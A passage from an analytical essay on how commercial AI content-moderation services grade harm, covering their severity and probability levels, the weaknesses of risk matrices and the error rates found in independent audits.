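A crime-fiction forum might want to allow violent fantasies at level 4 and block instructions at level 5, which it can do on the full scale but not on the short one.

The level definitions also mix several things that can vary separately: the text's topic (extremist groups), the writer's intent (glorifying violence), how graphic the text is, and its likely consequences (instructions for an attack). A news report about an extremist group could match the topic at level 6 but have much milder consequences than usable instructions at level 5. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) criticises an engineering method for a similar reason, because its 1-to-10 severity scale covers annoyances as well as failures of secondary functions,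 primary functions and safety.

On its hate scale, Microsoft defines level 2 as positive or protective content about identity groups that triggers a favourable emotional response, but gives "I hate you" as the example. The mismatch may come from condensing a longer definition. Microsoft's guide to content filters for AI models uses the names safe, low, medium and high, and its "low" level includes general hate speech against individuals as well as positive content about groups.

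That explains the example but not the order of the levels. A favourable statement about a group should not rank above a neutral one on a scale of harm. Kennedy and colleagues put supportive speech at the bottom of their hate speech scale, below neutral speech. Microsoft's example for level 1 is a sentence saying that police should not kill or mistreat Black people. This sentence also protects a group, so it could be level 2. Merging the levels doesn't remove the ambiguity, because level 1 becomes 0, or "safe", and level 2 becomes "low".

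In the same guide, the "medium" level for violence covers both instructions for killing someone and historical references to genocide that do not endorse it. An operator who blocks "medium" to stop the instructions may also block history lessons, although the guide elsewhere lists history and education among the safe contexts. For self-harm, "low" includes people describing their own experiences and seeking professional help, so blocking that level could keep someone who needs an answer from getting one.

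These are problems with the definitions, and the classifier may behave better or worse than they suggest. Microsoft's annotators may have worked from fuller instructions. But a customer choosing a setting has only the published definitions, which don't make clear whether "medium" means the content is harmful or merely concerns a grim subject.

Microsoft reports no harm probability alongside the level. The ambulance message would fit level 4 if read as a threat and level 0 or 1 if read as gym banter, and a single number can't show that the classifier is uncertain which applies. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* says that the service may be unable to judge content in context.

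### Amazon's levels and OpenAI's scores

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, has filters that rate how likely content is to be harmful. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists the levels as NONE, LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH confidence. AWS describes a statement rated as hate with HIGH confidence as very likely to be hateful. Like Google's probability levels, these levels don't measure how severe the harm would be.

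AWS names its settings by the strength of the filter, so a "high" filter blocks content at the LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH levels, while a "low" filter blocks only HIGH. But in Microsoft's guide, the "high" setting flags only the most severe content. The guide calls that setting the "most restrictive" and the "low" setting the "least restrictive", which looks like a mistake, because "low" flags everything that "high" does and more. An operator who switched from AWS to Microsoft and kept the setting "high" could go from the strictest filter to the most lenient.

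OpenAI's moderation service returns a score, rather than a band, for each of 13 categories. It has no separate severity score, but it uses narrower categories for some more serious harms, such as "harassment/threatening" within harassment and "violence/graphic" within violence.

Narrower categories of harm are harder to detect. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the model ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. Every narrower category scores below the broad one it belongs to. For example, the model scores 0.832 for harassment but 0.637 for threatening harassment, and 0.841 for self-harm but 0.673 for instructions for self-harm. This measure tends to be lower for rarer content, so part of the gap may come from the narrower categories having fewer examples. The tests date from September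 2024 and do not cover calibration.

The drawback of raw scores is that policies based on them may need recalibration when the model changes. OpenAI warns customers of this and plans to keep upgrading the model behind its scores. A provider that reports levels could move its cut points with each upgrade, so that HIGH keeps roughly the same meaning and customers don't have to change anything.

| Service | Quantity rated | What the customer gets |
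|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud | Probability and severity | Two scores and two sets of four levels |
| Google, developer API | Probability | Filter settings based on four levels |
| Microsoft | Severity | Eight levels for text, or four after merging |
| Amazon Bedrock | Probability, called confidence | Four levels |
| OpenAI | Probability, called confidence | A score and a yes/no flag per category |

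### What risk matrices do to a ranking

Google's either-score method combines a probability level and a severity level into one decision, so it is a small risk matrix. Cox identified several ways risk matrices go wrong, and a four-cell matrix is enough to show the main ones. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a cut point at 0.5, and the true size of a risk is their product. The matrix gives low priority if both are below 0.5, high priority if both are above, and medium priority otherwise.

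Range compression means that very different risks get the same rating. A risk whose probability and severity are both 0.01 has a product of 0.0001, and one whose probability and severity are both 0.49 has a product of 0.24, about 2,400 times as large. Both are rated low priority.

A rank reversal occurs when the matrix gives a smaller risk a higher priority than a larger one. For example, a risk with a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.05 gets medium priority with a product of 0.045, while a risk with 0.45 for both gets low priority even though its product is 0.20.

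Reversals are possible because the ranges overlap. Low-priority risks have products from 0 to 0.25, medium ones from 0 to 0.5, and high ones from 0.25 to 1. The matrix reliably ranks two risks only when one is low priority and the other is high. If probability and severity are independent and evenly spread, a quarter of risks are low and a quarter are high, so such pairs make up 2 × ¼ × ¼, or 12.5%, of random pairs. Cox's figure for typical matrices is under 10%.

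The matrix does worse than chance when severe risks tend to be improbable. Suppose the probability and severity of every risk add up to 0.8. No risk can then be high priority. Multiplying probability by severity gives between 0.15 and 0.16 for the low-priority risks, such as 0.4 and 0.4, but less than 0.15 for the medium ones, such as 0.7 and 0.1. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of risks with different priorities in the wrong order, while tossing a coin would get half of them right. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this negative correlation is quite common in practice.

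Cox's fuel-leak example, which Krisper retells, shows a reversal under a real US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency level. The small leak counts as negligible in severity and gets a medium priority, while the larger one counts as marginal or critical and gets a high priority. But the small leak adds up to

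1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds a week

which is more than five times as much fuel as the leak that gets priority. The top frequency level causes the error by treating 840 spills a week and one spill a week as equally frequent.

The example assumes damage depends on the total amount of fuel. If an ounce evaporates harmlessly but a ten-pound pool can catch fire, the matrix's order may be right.

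### Blocking when either score is high

The table uses scores from Google's sample outputs to test the either-score method, with the filter set to block only HIGH. The first two rows are score pairs that Google published. The last two are hypothetical items that recombine scores from its samples.

| Item | Probability | Severity | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's dangerous content sample | 0.954 (HIGH) | 0.434 (MEDIUM) | 0.414 | Blocked |
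| Google's harassment sample | 0.716 (MEDIUM) | 0.308 (MEDIUM) | 0.220 | Allowed |
| Hypothetical item A | 0.954 (HIGH) | 0.091 (NEGLIGIBLE) | 0.087 | Blocked |
| Hypothetical item B | 0.716 (MEDIUM) | 0.434 (MEDIUM) | 0.311 | Allowed |

The filter blocks item A and allows item B, although B's product is 3.6 times as large. Blocking on probability alone would give the same results, because no severity in the table is HIGH.

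Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm only if the probability is calibrated, a severity of 0.4 means twice the harm of 0.2, and severity measures how bad the harm would be if the content is harmful. If the severity score is already lowered because the content might be harmless, multiplying counts that uncertainty twice. Google's guide for app developers defines severity as conditional on the content being harmful, but its cloud guide is vaguer, and neither shows that the scores meet all these conditions.

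B has a larger expected harm than A even if the spacing of the severity scale is wrong. A's probability is 1.33 times B's, so B's harm only has to be more than 1.33 times as bad as A's, which is surely true if A is rated NEGLIGIBLE and B is rated MEDIUM.

Expected harm also leaves out the downside of blocking something harmless, and item B is more likely to be harmless. Suppose a wrongful block has a weight of 1 and a missed harm has a weight of k times its severity score. By the cost formula for decision thresholds, blocking A is worthwhile if k is above 0.53, and blocking B is worthwhile if k is above 0.91. An operator with a k of 0.7 would therefore be right to block A and allow B, as the filter does. But that operator would be treating a missed harm of the highest severity, 1, as less bad than a wrongful block. An operator who considers it at least as bad should block both items.

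The either-score method can also produce Cox's worst case. Suppose the cut point for HIGH is 0.8 on both scales and every item's two scores add up to 1. Blocked items then have products below 0.16 and allowed items have products from 0.16 to 0.25, so the filter blocks exactly the items with the least expected harm. Real scores won't fit this pattern exactly, but they may be negatively correlated.

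Some operators have good reasons to use the either-score method anyway. A children's site may want to ban even mild insults, along with anything that could be a grave threat, however unlikely. Reversals in the ranking of content by expected harm don't matter to such a site because it isn't trying to rank content that way.

### In defence of levels

Levels are easy to configure and explain. A team can agree to block "medium and above" without debating whether the threshold should be 0.43 or 0.47, and can tell users the rule. Many of the problems with risk matrices come from vague levels, and the scale's designer can define each level numerically.

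The UK National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats such as floods, defines its likelihood ranges numerically. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) gives the register's five ranges as below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%. Two risks in the same middle range therefore differ in likelihood by a factor of five at most. The register puts a 0.5% chance and a 10% chance in different ranges, while Google's NEGLIGIBLE appears to include both, along with a score of 0.229, which would be in the register's second-highest range. The register's impact scale is still ordinal, so it isn't safe to multiply likelihood by impact even though the likelihoods are defined.

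In two experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland and colleagues also found that a matrix was not always easier to understand than a short text. Understanding improved when the labels for the levels grew as fast as the risks, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a way for weather forecasters to combine probability and severity that avoids some of the reversals. The severity categories are nested, so "moderate or worse" includes "severe or worse", which includes "extreme". In the paper's rainfall example for Sydney, the three categories start at 100, 150 and 200 mm in a day. The forecaster gives a probability for each category, and cut points at 10%, 40% and 70% divide the probabilities into bands. Each combination of probability and severity has a warning level, and the service issues the highest one that applies.

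Nesting matters because separate categories can split a risk into parts that are each too small to trigger a warning. Suppose moderate, severe and extreme rain each have a 9% chance. If the lowest cut point is 10%, separate categories produce no warning, though they would produce one for an 11% chance of moderate rain alone. With nested categories, the first forecast counts as a 27% chance of moderate rain or worse.

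A moderation service could report nested probabilities too. An operator might block a message if the chance of at least mild harm is above 90%, or if the chance of severe harm is above 3%. This rule would block both the near-certain insult and the ambulance message, which has a 5% chance of being a real threat. It would allow a history lesson about a massacre that has a 0.1% chance of causing severe harm. Google's either-score method can't separate the ambulance message from the history lesson if both have a HIGH severity score, because its result then doesn't depend on the probability.

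Taggart and Wilke also provide scoring rules that reward forecasters for giving honest probabilities, so a weather service can check its warnings against measured rainfall. A moderation service would need a substitute for that measurement, such as severity ratings from a panel. Their method takes the matrix as given, so it can't correct an operator's mistake in assigning a response to a level.

### Independent tests

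For *Lost in Moderation*, the broadest independent audit, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial services in 2024. The audit covers OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. It also covers Microsoft, Google and Amazon services, but these are older or separate products (Azure Content Moderator, Google Natural Language and Amazon Comprehend), so the audit does not test the scales described above.

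The table shows error rates on Civil Comments, which contains mostly explicit hate written by people, and ToxiGen, which contains implicit hate and is partly machine-written. Half the texts in each are hateful.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
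| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's last figure may be a misprint, since the accuracy published with it implies that the service missed about 54%.

Part of the problem is where the thresholds are set. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones 83% of the time, but it missed three-quarters of the hateful texts while flagging almost no harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give better guidance on choosing thresholds.

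Changing the threshold would not fix errors in how the services rank texts. The services often relied on words for identity groups, such as "black", to predict hate. Google Natural Language labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested Azure Content Safety and Bedrock's filters on queries based on the EU AI Act. On average, Azure wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless queries and Bedrock 28%. Bedrock's rate ranged from 0 to 94% across 27 groups of queries, so its average is a poor guide to its rate for any one group. Azure's low rate is not necessarily a success, because a filter that flagged nothing would score 0. Azure's four harm categories cover little of what the Act regulates, so it may also have flagged few of the harmful queries.

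These error rates come from treating each rating as a yes/no decision, so they don't show whether content that Microsoft rates 6 is worse than content it rates 4, or whether Google's MEDIUM probability means the same for harassment as for hate speech. The providers' documentation doesn't show this either, because it describes what the levels should mean, not how often the classifier assigns them correctly. Microsoft says accuracy depends on the customer's content, so it declines to give a general figure and advises customers to test the service themselves.

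Microsoft suggests starting with about 50 texts per category. If a filter catches 40 of 50 harmful texts, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Checking the severity levels takes more texts, since 50 spread over four levels leave only about a dozen for each. The customer would also need people to rate the texts for severity without seeing the filter's rating, and enough of those texts would have to fall on both sides of the customer's planned blocking threshold.
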